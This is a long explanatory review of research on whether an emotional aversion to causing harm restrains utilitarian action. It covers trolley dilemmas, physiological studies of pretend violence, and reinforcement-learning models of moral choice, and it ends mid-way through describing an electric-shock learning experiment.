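# Emotional aversion to causing harm as a brake on utilitarian action

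## Killing one to save several: the dilemmas and the claim about emotion

Most people are very reluctant to harm another person with their own hands, and many stay reluctant even when the harm would save more lives than it takes. Psychologists and philosophers have long suspected that emotion causes much of this reluctance. If they are right, emotion may also act as a brake on utilitarian action. Utilitarianism is the moral theory that people should bring about the best total outcome for everyone, which sometimes means harming one person for the sake of several. Researchers study the question mostly with sacrificial dilemmas, in which harming one person is the way to save several others.

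Two of these cases come up often. In the switch case, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander can hit a switch that sends it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the footbridge case, the trolley is again heading for five people, but the bystander is on a bridge over the track, next to a big man. If the bystander pushes him off, his body will stop the trolley, killing him and saving the five. Both actions kill one person and save five, yet most people approve of hitting the switch and disapprove of pushing the man, according to Caviola and Greene's survey of the field, *Moral Psychology and Utilitarianism*.

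In *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, the largest comparison across countries, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) asked 70,000 website visitors what a man in the picture should do in each of three cases. On average across countries, 81% endorsed the sacrifice in the switch case, 72% in the loop case and 51% in the footbridge case. In the loop case, the bystander diverts the trolley onto a side track where one worker's body will stop it, so the worker's death seems to help save the five, but nobody touches him.

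The order of the three cases is much more reliable than the approval levels, since it was the same in all 42 countries. The 51% approval for the footbridge case may well be too high, because participants chose to visit the site, and Awad and colleagues estimate that a third of them were young, college-educated men. However, the researchers also cite separate data in which approval of footbridge-type sacrifices has risen for decades, to between 45% and 60% among people born after 1990, so it may no longer be true that most people refuse to push.

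Two differences between the cases explain most of the gap in people's judgments. In the footbridge case the man's death is the means of saving the five, while in the switch case the lone worker's death is a side effect of turning the trolley. The footbridge case also requires the bystander to shove someone, which psychologists call using personal force. Caviola and Greene describe a study that separated these two factors. When a switch opened a trapdoor under the man, 59% approved of dropping him onto the track, but only 31% approved when the bystander had to push him by hand. The man's death was the means of saving the five in both versions. Few moral theories give much weight to whether the bystander uses a hand or a switch, so emotion is a plausible explanation for the difference.

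### Three things that go by the name "utilitarian"

Classical utilitarianism says that people should always do whatever produces the greatest total well-being. In *Beyond Sacrificial Harm*, Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2017) distinguish two demands within this idea. The first is impartiality: a person's own welfare, or that of her children, counts for no more than a stranger's. For people in rich countries, this would mean giving away a good deal of money. The second is that no other moral rule may override the greater good. If killing an innocent person would do more good overall, utilitarianism requires the killing. In the bare footbridge story, where the push kills one person, saves five and has no other effects, a utilitarian has to push.

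Deontology, the rival family of theories, is built on rights and duties and holds that some acts, such as killing or lying, can be wrong even when they would prevent a greater harm. Deontological rules can allow exceptions, though researchers often write as if they were absolute. Kahane (2015), in *Sidetracked by trolleys*, points out that most people think lying is generally wrong but very few think it is always wrong. He expects most people would approve of the push if it saved a thousand lives. He also notes that Philippa Foot and Judith Jarvis Thomson, the philosophers who introduced the trolley cases, took utilitarianism to be false and were working on a puzzle within deontology. Psychologists later turned the cases into a test of who thinks like a utilitarian.

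That history has left the word "utilitarian" with three meanings, and a good deal of confusion in this field comes from sliding between them.

- A utilitarian response is an answer to a dilemma: approving or choosing the harm that saves more people, whatever the motive. (Rejecting the harm is a deontological response, again whatever the motive.)
- A utilitarian commitment is a principle that someone holds: impartial concern for everyone's welfare, including a willingness to make sacrifices of one's own.
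- A utilitarian act is something a person does in the world that leaves people better off overall, whether by harming someone or by giving something up.

A man with strong psychopathic traits (callousness, shallow emotion, manipulation and impulsivity) may say that pushing is fine because the victim's death does not bother him, yet never give money or time to a stranger. He gives the utilitarian response without being committed to utilitarianism or acting on it. Kahane and colleagues cite several studies in which people with more of these traits gave more utilitarian responses, and other work linking the same responses to egoism, the view that one should look after oneself. Their own questionnaire, the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, scores the two demands of utilitarianism separately, as acceptance of "instrumental harm" (hurting some people to help more) and "impartial beneficence" (concern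 for everyone's welfare alike). The two scores were independent among ordinary people but closely related among moral philosophers, presumably because philosophers have thought about how one is supposed to follow from the other.

People who give a kidney to a stranger show nearly the reverse of this man's pattern. They undergo surgery so that someone they have never met can live, which is about as clear a utilitarian act as ordinary life offers. *Moral foundations, values, and judgments in extraordinary altruists* (Amormino, Ploe and Marsh, 2022) compared 61 such donors with 58 similar people who had not donated. Each extra point on impartial beneficence raised the odds that someone was a donor by 65%. Acceptance of instrumental harm made no difference to the odds, so the donors' commitment to helping strangers did not come with a greater readiness to sacrifice other people.

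People's stated principles can also fail to predict what they do. *Mapping the moral architecture of effective and extraordinary altruism* (Law, Syropoulos and colleagues, 2025) studied 119 effective altruists, people who try to do as much good as possible with their money and time, using evidence to decide how. They scored higher on impartial beneficence than both organ donors and a comparison group, and about one standard deviation higher than either on instrumental harm. Yet the effective altruists who endorsed impartial beneficence more strongly were no more likely than the others to pick the high-impact charity in a donation task. This is weak evidence that principles don't affect behavior, because the task involved a single real dollar that was not the participant's own, and the group's high scores may have varied too little to reveal a relationship, but it is still a reason not to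 infer conduct from a questionnaire.

Someone can also kill one person to save several without being committed to everyone's welfare equally. In July 1884, three English sailors and a cabin boy were adrift in a lifeboat without food or water. The boy was severely ill, and the captain cut his throat with a penknife so that the other three could eat him. As in a sacrificial dilemma, one died so that more might live. But the captain was one of the three, so we can't infer from his act whether he cared about everyone's welfare equally.

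Kahane gives another reason to distinguish giving the utilitarian response from being committed to utilitarianism. He argues that most people who approve of killing one to save five are not trying to maximise anything. A real utilitarian should also consider it a duty to kill fifty people to save fifty-one, and Kahane doubts that more than a handful would agree. Most respondents seem to hold the weaker view that the sacrifice is permissible when enough lives are at stake in an emergency, which plenty of non-utilitarians also believe. Kahane is partly guessing how people would respond to cases that researchers have seldom put to them, but his guesses are hard to dispute.

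### The brake claim, link by link

The idea that emotion restrains utilitarian action is really a chain of four claims.

1. People feel an aversion to causing harm.
2. The aversion shifts their judgment against harmful acts that would save more people.
3. It also shifts their conduct.
4. Without it, more people would act on utilitarian conclusions.

Each link needs its own kind of evidence, and evidence for an early link does not carry over to a later one.

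The first link is the easiest to test. Researchers can ask people how upset a harmful act would make them, or measure their heart rate and blood pressure while they perform or imagine one. The results are best compared with those for a harmless act that takes the same physical effort, because swinging a hammer raises the pulse even when it harms no one.

One way to test the second link is to compare people. If aversion drives judgment, people who feel more of it should condemn sacrifices more, and *Bad Actions or Bad Outcomes?* (Miller, Hannikainen and Cushman, 2014) found this in four experiments. But the correlation doesn't show which causes which. Someone may be upset by the thought of stabbing because they firmly believe it is wrong. Stronger evidence would come from changing the feeling and seeing whether the judgment changes too, or from patients whose brain damage has already changed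 the feeling.

Concern for reputation is a rival explanation for refusals, and it doesn't require any aversion to causing harm. Awad and colleagues found less approval of sacrifice in countries where people have few chances to replace old friends and partners with new ones (across countries, approval in the footbridge case correlated at 0.64 with the ease of forming new relationships). They suggest that people who cannot easily find new friends have more to lose by sounding cold, because other studies show that people trust someone less if he endorses the sacrifice. A study of the second link has to distinguish refusals that come from aversion from those that come from wanting to look trustworthy, which is difficult if it records only people's answers.

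Testing the third link requires watching people act. A person may judge that pushing is right but be unable to bring himself to do it, in which case the aversion restrains his conduct even more than his opinion. Or he may condemn the push in a hypothetical case but do it in a real emergency. Researchers cannot distinguish these two cases with questionnaires. An experiment would help if participants faced a real victim, or one they believed to be real, and researchers also knew how much aversion each participant felt.

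The fourth link is the most open to objection because it depends on people already having a utilitarian conclusion that they would act on if the aversion were gone. Many people may have no such conclusion. A woman who refuses to push because she thinks the man has a right not to be used would presumably still refuse without the aversion. An egoist who lost his aversion would have one less reason not to hurt people, but no new reason to help them. The evidence therefore has to show that people with less aversion do more of the harm that saves others, without a matching rise in harm that benefits only themselves or nobody. It also has to compare people who are otherwise alike, which is difficult because people who lack the aversion often lack other feelings too, including concern for the five.

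### Dual-process theory, and what "emotion" means here

The leading account of how the aversion might work is dual-process theory, which Joshua Greene and his colleagues developed. It holds that automatic emotion and controlled reasoning compete to produce a moral judgment. The thought of shoving a man off a bridge triggers a quick negative feeling against doing it, while slower reasoning compares one death with five and favours the push. When the feeling is strong, as in the footbridge case, it usually prevails and the person gives a deontological response. Reasoning prevails more easily in the switch case, where the feeling is weak. Greene's group first argued for the theory using brain imaging, and critics have disputed what the images show. The theory is chiefly an account of the second link, so it can be right about judgment even if the third and fourth links fail.

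"Emotion" is a loose word for what the theory describes. Psychologists often say "affect", which means feeling or emotion together with the bodily changes that go with it. For example, a driver who has narrowly missed a cyclist has a lurching stomach and a racing heart before he has formed any view about whose fault it was. Two kinds of affect matter for the dilemmas, and Miller and colleagues' questionnaire gives an everyday example of each.

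Action aversion is distress at performing a type of act that usually causes harm, even when no harm will follow. For example, many people would dislike stabbing a fellow actor in the neck during a play, even if they knew the stage knife's blade would retract. Outcome aversion is distress at a victim's suffering or death, whoever or whatever causes it. Someone on a beach might wince at seeing a stranger step on broken glass, although nobody has done anything wrong.

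Pushing someone off the footbridge can provoke both distress about the act and distress about the outcome, since it combines a violent act with a death. Distress about outcomes has trouble explaining why approval is so much lower for the push than for the switch, since both cases offer a choice between one death and five, unless a victim within arm's reach is more vivid than one down the track. It can also favor pushing, because the deaths of the five are distressing too. Distress about the act avoids both problems because the shove provokes it and the switch largely does not. Miller and Cushman (2013), in *Aversive for Me, Wrong for You*, argued on this basis that earlier theories had relied too heavily on empathy with the victim. A later reply, *Not just bad actions*, defends a role for concern about outcomes as well.

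## What the aversion responds to: the act itself or the victim's suffering

Distress about the act explains people's different answers to the footbridge and switch dilemmas better than distress about the death does. The two explanations also lead to different predictions about how people react when they do something violent.

Suppose a woman hates to see anyone suffer. She should be about as upset watching a stranger smash a man's shin with a hammer as she would be smashing it herself, since the man's injury is the same. If she knows the shin is plastic, neither should bother her much. But if swinging a hammer at someone is what upsets her, doing it should be worse than watching it, and it should still be unpleasant when she knows the shin is plastic. Miller and colleagues point out that people can feel the same conflict outside morality. For example, someone may be unable to eat a piece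 of fudge shaped like feces, although she knows it will taste delicious.

### Pretend violence in the laboratory

Cushman, Gray and colleagues (2012), in *Simulating Murder*, tested these predictions by having people commit pretend violence. They recruited 108 adults and divided them into three groups. One group performed five acts in a fixed order, with a male research assistant as the victim:

1. smashing his shin with a hammer (he wore a plastic pipe under a fake trouser leg)
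2. smashing his hand with a rock (the hand was rubber)
3. firing a heavy metal replica of a handgun into his face
4. drawing a rubber knife across his throat
5. smacking a realistic baby doll against a table

A second group watched another experimenter do the same five things. The third group, a control for physical effort, made similar movements that harm nobody, such as hammering an imaginary nail, slicing a cardboard loaf with the rubber knife or knocking the dust out of a hand broom. Before each act, the experimenter explained that it was pretend and would cause no harm, then left the participant alone for a minute to think about it.

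The researchers measured how much participants' blood vessels tightened, which earlier studies had linked to negative stress. They calculated total peripheral resistance, the body's overall resistance to blood flow, by dividing average blood pressure by the amount of blood the heart pumps per minute and multiplying by 80. Each participant's score was the rise above their resting level.

The readings from the minute before the first act are the most informative, because nobody had yet done or seen anything violent. Resistance rose by an average of 89.8 among people about to perform the harm, 30.7 among those about to watch it and 29.9 among those about to do something harmless. Expecting to watch a man get hit on the shin with a hammer therefore had about the same effect as expecting to hammer an imaginary nail, while expecting to strike the shin had roughly three times the effect. Across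 all the readings taken before an act, the averages were 75, 34 and 29 respectively.

Concern for the victim doesn't easily explain this, because everyone knew that nobody would get hurt. Some participants may have imagined a real injury anyway, but as Cushman and colleagues argue, the people watching could imagine it too. This argument is good but not conclusive. An injury may be easier to imagine when your own hand is holding the hammer. People may also worry about what the experimenters will think of someone who agrees to beat a baby doll against a table, and the person doing it would worry more.

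The participants' own reports fit the other prediction. On a mood questionnaire given after all five acts were over, those who had performed the harm and those who had watched it both reported more negative feelings than the harmless group, but the two groups didn't differ. The questionnaire may have come too late to catch an earlier difference. Still, the evidence here for a special aversion to doing harm comes only from the blood vessel measurements.

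The study also lost a lot of data, with 33 people dropped from the physiological analysis because of equipment failures, experimenter errors or implausible readings. The researchers also excluded one person who refused to perform any of the acts, although that refusal might be the clearest sign of aversion in the experiment. Scores varied so much within each group that many people who performed the harm must have reacted less than many who watched it.

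Afterwards the participants judged five sacrificial dilemmas, including one about smothering a crying baby to hide a family from enemy soldiers. People whose resistance had risen more were less willing to endorse the sacrifice, with a correlation of −0.32 among 71 people. The correlation was strongest in the group that had watched (−0.49), whereas a reaction to performing violence would be expected to produce the strongest correlation in the group that performed it. With about 25 people in each group, though, the difference may be due to chance. Committing five pretend assaults had provoked the aversion, but it didn't change people's later judgments, which were much like those of the other two groups.

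In a separate study, Cushman and colleagues measured the same bodily reaction in another 108 people while they counted backwards in sevens, a standard way of causing stress. The participants then judged whether it was acceptable to push someone off an overloaded lifeboat to save the others on board. Those who had reacted more strongly to the counting rated the push as less acceptable on a seven-point scale, but their reactions had no relation to whether they answered yes or no. The correlation with the ratings was −0.31, based on only 51 people with usable data. Counting backwards hurts nobody, so this study links disapproval of the push to a general sensitivity to stress, not specifically to violence.

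### Which kind of distress predicts condemnation

Pretend violence separates the act from the suffering, but it can't easily show which one people rely on when they judge someone else. To study this, Miller and colleagues used questionnaires that had people rate, from 1 to 7, how much it would upset them to do things that are violent in form but harmless, such as shooting at a consenting friend behind bulletproof glass. They also asked about witnessing suffering that nobody had caused on purpose, such as hearing a frightened child cry. To allow for people who are upset by everything, they included annoyances such as hearing the birthday song 100 times in a row. They then compared the ratings with how wrong people thought it was to harm one person to save several.

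| Experiment by Miller and colleagues | Participants | What people judged | Correlation of wrongness with action aversion | Correlation of wrongness with outcome aversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 330 | Six dilemmas, straight after the questionnaire | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 93 | Thirteen dilemmas, two to three years before the questionnaire | 0.31 | 0.18 (not significant) |
| 3 | 146, half for each aversion | Six dilemmas, with the key questions hidden among fillers | 0.49 | 0.15 (not significant) |
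| 4 | 161 | Six dilemmas with direct harm (65 people) or indirect harm (96 people) | 0.38 direct, 0.31 indirect | No outcome questions |
| 5 | 153 in three groups | 23 methods of mercy killing | 0.66 across methods | 0.68 across methods (expected suffering) |

In the first experiment, the two kinds of aversion predicted participants' moral judgments equally well. But the participants had rated how upsetting they found guns and knives just minutes before they judged dilemmas about killing, and they may have tried to be consistent. The second experiment avoided this problem by using people who had judged the dilemmas years earlier. Action aversion still predicted their judgments (standardized coefficient 0.32), but outcome aversion predicted almost nothing once the researchers controlled for action aversion (0.01).

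Feeling for the victim may still matter. The same 93 people also completed a standard questionnaire on empathic concern (sympathy for people in trouble), and their scores predicted their condemnation about as well as action aversion did. They filled it in at the same sitting as the dilemmas, so a wish to be consistent may have inflated that relationship too.

The fifth experiment is the most informative because it compared different acts as well as different people. Participants read about John, a terminally ill man who wants to die, and Carl, who agrees to kill him. One group rated how wrong it would be for Carl to use each of 23 methods, including pills, a pillow and a gunshot to the head. Another group rated how much suffering each method would cause. A third group imagined acting out each killing in a film, on a set where nobody could get hurt, and rated how much that would upset them.

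People's ratings of how much they would dislike acting out a method were only weakly correlated with their ratings of how much suffering it would cause (r = 0.13). Both ratings strongly predicted how wrong a method seemed, and together they explained 79% of the differences in wrongness between methods. That figure is based on group averages, which are much less noisy than individual opinions, so it doesn't show how well the ratings explain any one person's judgments.

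This experiment also suggests that people don't find an act upsetting only because they think it is wrong. If they did, anything that made a method seem more wrong should also have made it more upsetting to act out. Expected suffering made methods seem much more wrong, but it didn't make them noticeably more upsetting to perform on a film set.

Miller and colleagues suggest that suffering mattered a lot for mercy killings and little for sacrificial dilemmas because the number of people at risk differs. Only one person can suffer in a mercy killing, while in a dilemma distress at suffering can favor either choice.

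Reynolds and Conway, in *Not just bad actions* (2018), tested a version of this idea in two studies with 558 people. An ordinary dilemma question makes people choose between saving lives and avoiding harm, so a stronger wish to do one looks like a weaker wish to do the other. Reynolds and Conway therefore used process dissociation, which estimates a person's concern for outcomes and rejection of harm separately from paired dilemmas. Ordinary scoring gave the same result that Miller and colleagues had found. With separate estimates, people with more outcome aversion scored higher on both concern for outcomes and rejection of harm.

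For example, someone who is very upset by suffering may feel terrible about both the man on the footbridge and the five people on the track. Asked to rate how acceptable it is to push the man, she may give the same answer as someone who doesn't care much about any of them. Anyone who looked only at the answers would conclude that her distress had no effect, when it had two opposing effects that cancelled out.

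Distress at suffering shapes moral judgment, but it is a poor brake on utilitarian action, because someone who lost it would have less reason both to spare the man and to rescue the others. Action aversion is a better candidate because it discourages only the harmful act.

### Features that make an act harder to accept

If people are averse to the act itself, some of its features should matter more than others. The best studied is personal force. *Pushing Moral Buttons* (Greene, Cushman and colleagues, 2009) defines it as force that comes from the agent's own muscles and directly affects the victim, as in a push. The paper distinguishes it from touching the victim and from standing near him. Someone who shoves a man with a long pole uses personal force without touching him. In the trapdoor comparison in Caviola and Greene's survey, the push won only about half as much approval as the switch,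 which gives an idea of how much personal force can matter.

However, personal force has this effect only when the agent intends to use the victim. The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, describes a version in which the agent accidentally knocks the victim off the bridge while trying to reach a switch that will save the five. Students judged this less harshly than a deliberate push, although the agent's body still knocks the victim to his death. So the aversion can't be a reaction to muscle movements alone.

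According to Greene's *Solving the Trolley Problem* (2016), whether harm is a means or a side effect has a relatively weak effect on moral judgments when the agent uses no personal force. That fits the high approval in Awad and colleagues' survey for the loop case, in which nobody touches the worker.

Personal force also affects moral judgments outside the United States. *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma* (2022) repeated the experiments of Greene and colleagues in 45 countries on all inhabited continents, and found the effect in the Western, Eastern and Southern groups of countries. In Western countries, the researchers found that personal force mattered more when the agent intended the harm, but elsewhere this result depended on which participants they excluded. They found no strong link between a country's individualism or collectivism and its people's judgments.

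Children everywhere could learn that pushing people hurts them, so this finding doesn't show that the aversion is innate. The 45-country study also measured moral judgments rather than distress, so it shows that people widely object to personal force, but not that they feel the same thing when they do.

*Effects of Instrumentality and Personal Force on Deontological and Utilitarian Inclinations* reports three experiments that used process dissociation. Personal force and using the victim as a means each affected people's rejection of harm and their concern for outcomes in opposite directions. Lower approval of a push therefore only partly reflects how much people dislike pushing, because the push also changes how much weight they give to the lives it would save.

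People's judgments also depend on facts unrelated to how an act looks or feels. In *Moral judgment reloaded*, a study that tested a revised set of dilemmas, participants were more willing to sacrifice someone when their own lives were at stake and when the victim would have died anyway. Smothering someone takes the same movements whether or not the person is about to die. These differences in willingness probably come from self-interest or from weighing consequences, so a theory of action aversion shouldn't be expected to explain them.

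In *Killing for the greater good*, McDonald, Defever and Navarrete (2017) measured bodily arousal while people faced the dilemmas in virtual reality. They analyzed data from 222 students, who could pull a lever to divert a railcar (the switch scene) or push a digital man off a platform (the footbridge scene). Electrodes on the fingers recorded skin conductance, which rises when people sweat. Arousal was somewhat higher in the footbridge scene than in the switch scene (0.13 against 0.04, in units scaled to each person's own readings). Among the 94 people with readings both before and after they acted, arousal in the footbridge scene fell from 0.34 to 0.02 after the push, with no such fall in the switch scene. This is the pattern we would expect if the arousal acts as a brake, since a brake has no use once the act is done.

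The design leaves other explanations open. Arousal was also higher on the footbridge in a version where the railcar was already going to miss the five, so pushing the man couldn't save anyone. And 185 of the 222 students faced the footbridge before the switch, so they may have been more aroused there partly because the experience was new. Far fewer people pushed the man (52%) than pulled the lever (93%), but the difference in arousal didn't reliably account for this. McDonald and colleagues suspect that arousal protects people from a bad reputation, since pushing someone is harder to deny than pulling a lever, but their experiment didn't test that directly.

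Personal force alone doesn't easily explain the aversion to firing a gun. Greene notes that people react badly to firing a fake gun at someone, although pulling a trigger is much more like hitting a switch than like pushing. This is probably because people have come to associate guns with injury. On this view, pushes, punches and stabs are upsetting because they so often hurt someone, and most of them happen to involve personal force.

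An experiment by Dillon and Cushman, which Miller and colleagues describe from a manuscript then in preparation, compared usual and unusual ways of hurting someone. In the usual versions, participants pretended to shoot a person by pulling a trigger, or to hit someone's foot with a hammer. In the unusual versions, they pulled the trigger with a string, or dropped the hammer onto the foot using a rope and pulley. The imagined harm was the same, but participants' blood pressure rose more when they considered the usual versions. This supports the idea that familiarity matters, although pulling a string also puts some distance between the person and the victim, which may account for part of the difference.

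### Harm that doesn't feel like violence

If the aversion depends on how closely an act resembles familiar violence, it will sometimes be absent when it is needed most. Cushman and colleagues give the examples of signing an order to have someone tortured and pressing a button that releases a bomb. In both cases the person knows what will happen, but signing the order takes the same movement of the pen as signing a birthday card, and pressing a button does not resemble killing.

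Miller and colleagues argue that failing to act has no characteristic movement that people could associate with injury, so it doesn't become unpleasant the way a punch or a stab does. Someone who would never push a stranger into a pond may therefore feel very little when walking past one who is drowning. This difference could help explain why people judge harmful acts more severely than equally harmful failures to act.

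Action aversion may also respond to some harms done without personal force. In their fourth experiment, Miller and colleagues used dilemmas in which nobody applies personal force and the victim's death is a side effect. People with more action aversion still condemned these sacrifices more, though the relationship was only borderline significant after controlling for age, gender, religiosity and general sensitivity to unpleasant events. The researchers suggest that people can also become averse to an abstract type of act, such as "murder" or "doing harm". If so, an official whose signature will lead to a man's death might feel some of what he would feel if he were stabbing him, but only if he thinks of signing as killing rather than as paperwork.

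Weak aversion doesn't guarantee lenient judgment either. *Ordinary citizens are more severe towards verbal than nonverbal hate-motivated incidents* began with the hypothesis that people would be less likely to denounce hateful words than other hateful acts with the same consequences, because speaking provokes less action aversion. People were harsher on the words, so they can evidently condemn an act for reasons other than how unpleasant it would be to perform.

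But condemning an act as an observer is different from having to overcome distress to do it. A commander who could end a war sooner by bombing a town would feel much less of this distress than a bystander who had to push one man off a bridge, even though the commander's decision might kill thousands. The same would be true of a commander who had no good reason to bomb the town.

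## How the aversion is learned and how it enters a decision

Pushing someone may feel so much worse than pressing a button that releases a bomb because most people pushed and hit other children when they were small and saw what happened next, whereas almost nobody has pressed such a button. In 1995 the psychologist James Blair proposed an explanation of how children learn the difference, which he called the violence inhibition mechanism.

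Blair drew on observations of animals that hold back from violence. As Miller and Cushman describe his account, it needs only one inborn reaction, an aversion to other people's distress. Suppose a small boy shoves his sister and she cries. Her crying makes him recoil, and he stops. Because he has the shove in mind at that moment, he starts to associate it with the unpleasant feeling. Psychologists call this conditioning, the same process by which a dog that hears a bell before every meal comes to drool at the bell. After this has happened enough times, the boy dislikes the thought of shoving someone even when nobody is crying.

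On this account, action aversion develops from outcome aversion. A child who didn't mind making other people cry wouldn't learn to dislike shoving them. Neither would a child who minded but was bad at learning from unpleasant experiences. Cushman (2013), in *Action, Outcome, and Value*, cites evidence that people with psychopathy have both problems, and that their trouble with learning extends well beyond moral matters.

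Blair also thought the mechanism explained why people treat hitting someone as a different kind of offence from breaking a convention, such as a dress code. In a later article, Blair cites research in which children made this distinction from the age of 39 months. By that age, children could have learned it from seeing others cry, but they could also have learned it from parents telling them not to hit.

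The main alternative is that the aversion is inborn. Greene and his colleagues suggested in 2004 that our ancestors evolved a dislike of close-up violence because it limited aggression. Miller and Cushman knew of no later research that had identified such a response. An inborn dislike of shoving would also not explain the aversion to firing a fake gun.

### A value stored on the act

Blair's mechanism explains how an act becomes unpleasant, but not how that unpleasantness competes with the prospect of saving five lives. Cushman and Crockett (2013, *Models of morality*) each proposed an answer based on reinforcement learning, the study of how people, animals and computer programs learn from reward and punishment.

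Both accounts start from two ways of deciding how good an act is. A model-based value comes from using a mental model of how the world works to forecast the act's results in the present case, then adding up how good or bad those results are. A model-free value is one that past experience has already attached to the act. Using it requires no forecast and takes much less effort, but the value can be badly out of date.

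A well-known experiment with rats shows the difference. Researchers train a hungry rat to press a lever for food, feed it until it no longer wants to eat, and put it back in the box. Under some conditions the rat keeps pressing, because pressing has acquired a value of its own that remains when the food is no longer worth having. Under other conditions the rat stops, which suggests that rats can also use a forecast of the outcome. The people who hated hitting a plastic shin in the pretend-violence experiments were like the rat that keeps pressing. Hitting the shin harmed no one, but the act kept the negative value it had acquired from real harm.

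The stored value changes a little after each experience, according to this rule:

Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

Q is the value stored for the act, r is how good or bad the latest result was, and α is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far each new experience moves the value. The arrow means that the quantity on the right replaces the old Q. In Cushman's example, a person expects 1.3 from an act and gets 2.0, so the stored value rises to 1.5. The error was 0.7 and the value moved by 0.2, so the learning rate is about 0.29. Only the stored value has to be remembered, so a woman can end up with a strongly negative value for pushing people without being able to recall ever pushing anyone.

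These values depend on the situation as well as the movement. Swinging a hammer at a nail usually turns out well and swinging one at a shin usually turns out badly, so a person stores a different value for each.

Cushman argues that people refuse to push the man off the footbridge because they attach a negative value directly to the act, so they count the push itself as bad on top of its results. The seemingly simpler explanation, that they just learn to associate pushing with harm, wouldn't account for their refusal. The story already tells them that pushing will kill him and that not pushing will kill five others, so an association that merely reminded them of the harm would add nothing.

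A harder problem is that almost no one has pushed a man off a bridge, and presumably few of the people who recoiled from firing a replica handgun had ever shot anybody. An aversion to pushing people in general might be enough to explain the first case. For the second, Cushman relies on learning from others. In experiments with electric shocks, people who only watch someone else get shocked after a signal, or are told that a shock will follow it, start to sweat when the signal appears. Crockett adds that people may also learn by imagining an act and its results, so that their forecast changes the stored value they use later. An aversion could then also weaken if someone came to believe the act was harmless.

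The evidence that people learn by watching others is weaker for acts than for signals. Ayars (2016), in *Can model-free reinforcement learning explain deontological moral judgments?*, notes that some brain-imaging studies found the expected learning signal when people watched someone else act and get rewarded, but other studies did not. This matters because people have never committed most of the violence they condemn.

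### A worked example

A made-up example shows how a stored value can tip a decision. The numbers are purely illustrative.

A girl starts with no feelings about pushing people, so the value she stores for pushing is 0. Every time she pushes someone, or sees someone pushed, it ends badly, which counts as −1. Her learning rate is 0.2. After the first time, the value is 0 + 0.2 × (−1 − 0) = −0.20. After the second, it is −0.20 + 0.2 × (−1 + 0.20) = −0.36. Each change is smaller than the last because the bad result surprises her less. After the tenth, the value is about −0.89.

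Years later she is standing on the footbridge. She forecasts that pushing the man will kill one person and save five, which gives the push a model-based value of +0.5. She then combines the two values in a weighted sum:

score = w × (model-based value) + (1 − w) × (model-free value)

If the forecast has a weight of 0.6 and the stored value has a weight of 0.4, pushing scores 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × (−0.89), or about −0.06. Doing nothing scores 0, so she doesn't push. If she could save the five by pulling an unfamiliar lever, she would have no stored value to count against it, so pulling it would score +0.30 and she would do it.

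| Case | Model-based value | Stored value | Score | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing, after ten bad experiences | +0.5 | −0.89 | −0.06 | Refuse |
| Pulling an unfamiliar lever | +0.5 | 0 | +0.30 | Pull |
| Pushing, with the stored value set to zero | +0.5 | 0 | +0.30 | Push |
| Pushing, after ten bad experiences, with many more lives at stake | +1.0 | −0.89 | +0.24 | Push |
| Pushing, with the stored value set to zero, by someone who cares only about staying out of prison | −0.2 | 0 | −0.12 | Refuse |

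The third row illustrates the claim that the aversion acts as a brake. The woman makes the same forecast as in the first row and has the same concern for the six people involved, but removing the stored value is enough to make her push.

The fourth row shows that a large enough benefit outweighs the stored value, which fits Kahane's guess that most people would approve of the push if it saved a thousand lives.

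In the last row, there was no utilitarian conclusion for the aversion to hold back, so removing it doesn't produce a utilitarian act. Cushman makes the general point that forecasting consequences leads to the utilitarian response only if the person values lives most and values them about equally. Someone could forecast just as carefully while caring mainly about his reputation or the law.

Cushman also objects to describing the contest as emotion against reason. Knowing that five is more than one doesn't move anybody to act unless they care whether the five live. In the example, the +0.5 depends on feeling as much as the −0.89 does. If a woman lost all feeling, both values would be zero, and she would have no reason to push or to hold back.

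Real choices are less consistent than the last column of the table suggests. Crockett describes models that add up the values and then convert the total into a probability. Yu, Siegel and Crockett (2018), in *Modeling Morality in 3‐D*, give the usual formula, in which the probability of choosing the harmful option is 1/(1 + e^(−βV)). V is the harmful option's score relative to the alternative, and β sets how closely a person's choices follow the scores. If β is 5, the woman would push the man 43% of the time and pull the lever 82% of the time. A score of −0.06 for pushing therefore describes someone who is badly torn, not someone who flatly refuses. Cushman, Young and Greene (2010), in *Our multi-system moral psychology*, treat this sense of conflict as evidence of two processes, since a single process would have nothing to conflict with.

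### The same lever, judged differently

Stored values for pushing and pulling can't explain every difference between the dilemmas. People disapprove more of pulling a lever that drops a man through a trapdoor than of pulling one that diverts the trolley onto him, although the movement is the same. His death is the means of saving the five only in the trapdoor case.

To solve this, Cushman proposes that people can store values for plans as well as movements. A person who uses the trapdoor has to adopt "harm this man" as a step in the plan. Plans with that step have usually led to tears or punishment, so adopting it has a negative value. Someone who diverts the trolley only has to adopt "divert the trolley", which has no such history.

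Crockett suggests that people flinch from thinking about a death and so give less weight to the outcomes that follow from it. She attributes this to a third influence on choice, the Pavlovian system, which consists of fixed reflexes such as freezing or withdrawing when something bad is coming. Suppose, again for illustration, that saving five people is worth +5, one death is worth −1, and flinching halves the weight of the death and of everything that depends on it. When the man is on the side track, the rescue doesn't depend on his death, so pulling the lever is worth 5 − 0.5 = 4.5. In the trapdoor case, the rescue does depend on his death, so its weight is halved too and pulling the lever is worth 2.5 − 0.5 = 2. Without the flinch, pulling the lever would be worth 4 in both cases.

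Both proposals fit the pattern, but they were designed to. Ayars objects that Cushman's version depends on unproven assumptions about how people store values for plans. Crockett presents hers as a possibility, and her evidence for this kind of flinching comes from studies of other decisions.

### Learning to avoid shocking a stranger

A weighted sum can reproduce almost any pair of answers to two dilemmas if researchers have enough freedom to choose the weights and values. The theory becomes more convincing if they can measure a weight from people's behavior. Lockwood, Klein-Flügge and colleagues (2020) did this using painful electric shocks in *Model-free decision making is prioritized when learning to avoid harming others*.

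Forty-one adults took part, and the main analysis covers 36 of them. Each made 272 sets of choices, through which they accumulated electric shocks for themselves in some blocks and for a stranger in others. They had seen only the stranger's gloved hand, waving from the other side of a door. The researchers told them that a tenth of the shocks would be delivered at the end.

Each round had two stages. Participants first picked one of two pictures, which took them to one of two colored zones. Each picture led to its usual zone about 70% of the time and to the other zone about 30%. In the zone, they picked between two more pictures and found out whether their choice had led to a shock. The chance of a shock from each of these second-stage pictures changed gradually during the experiment, so participants had to keep learning.

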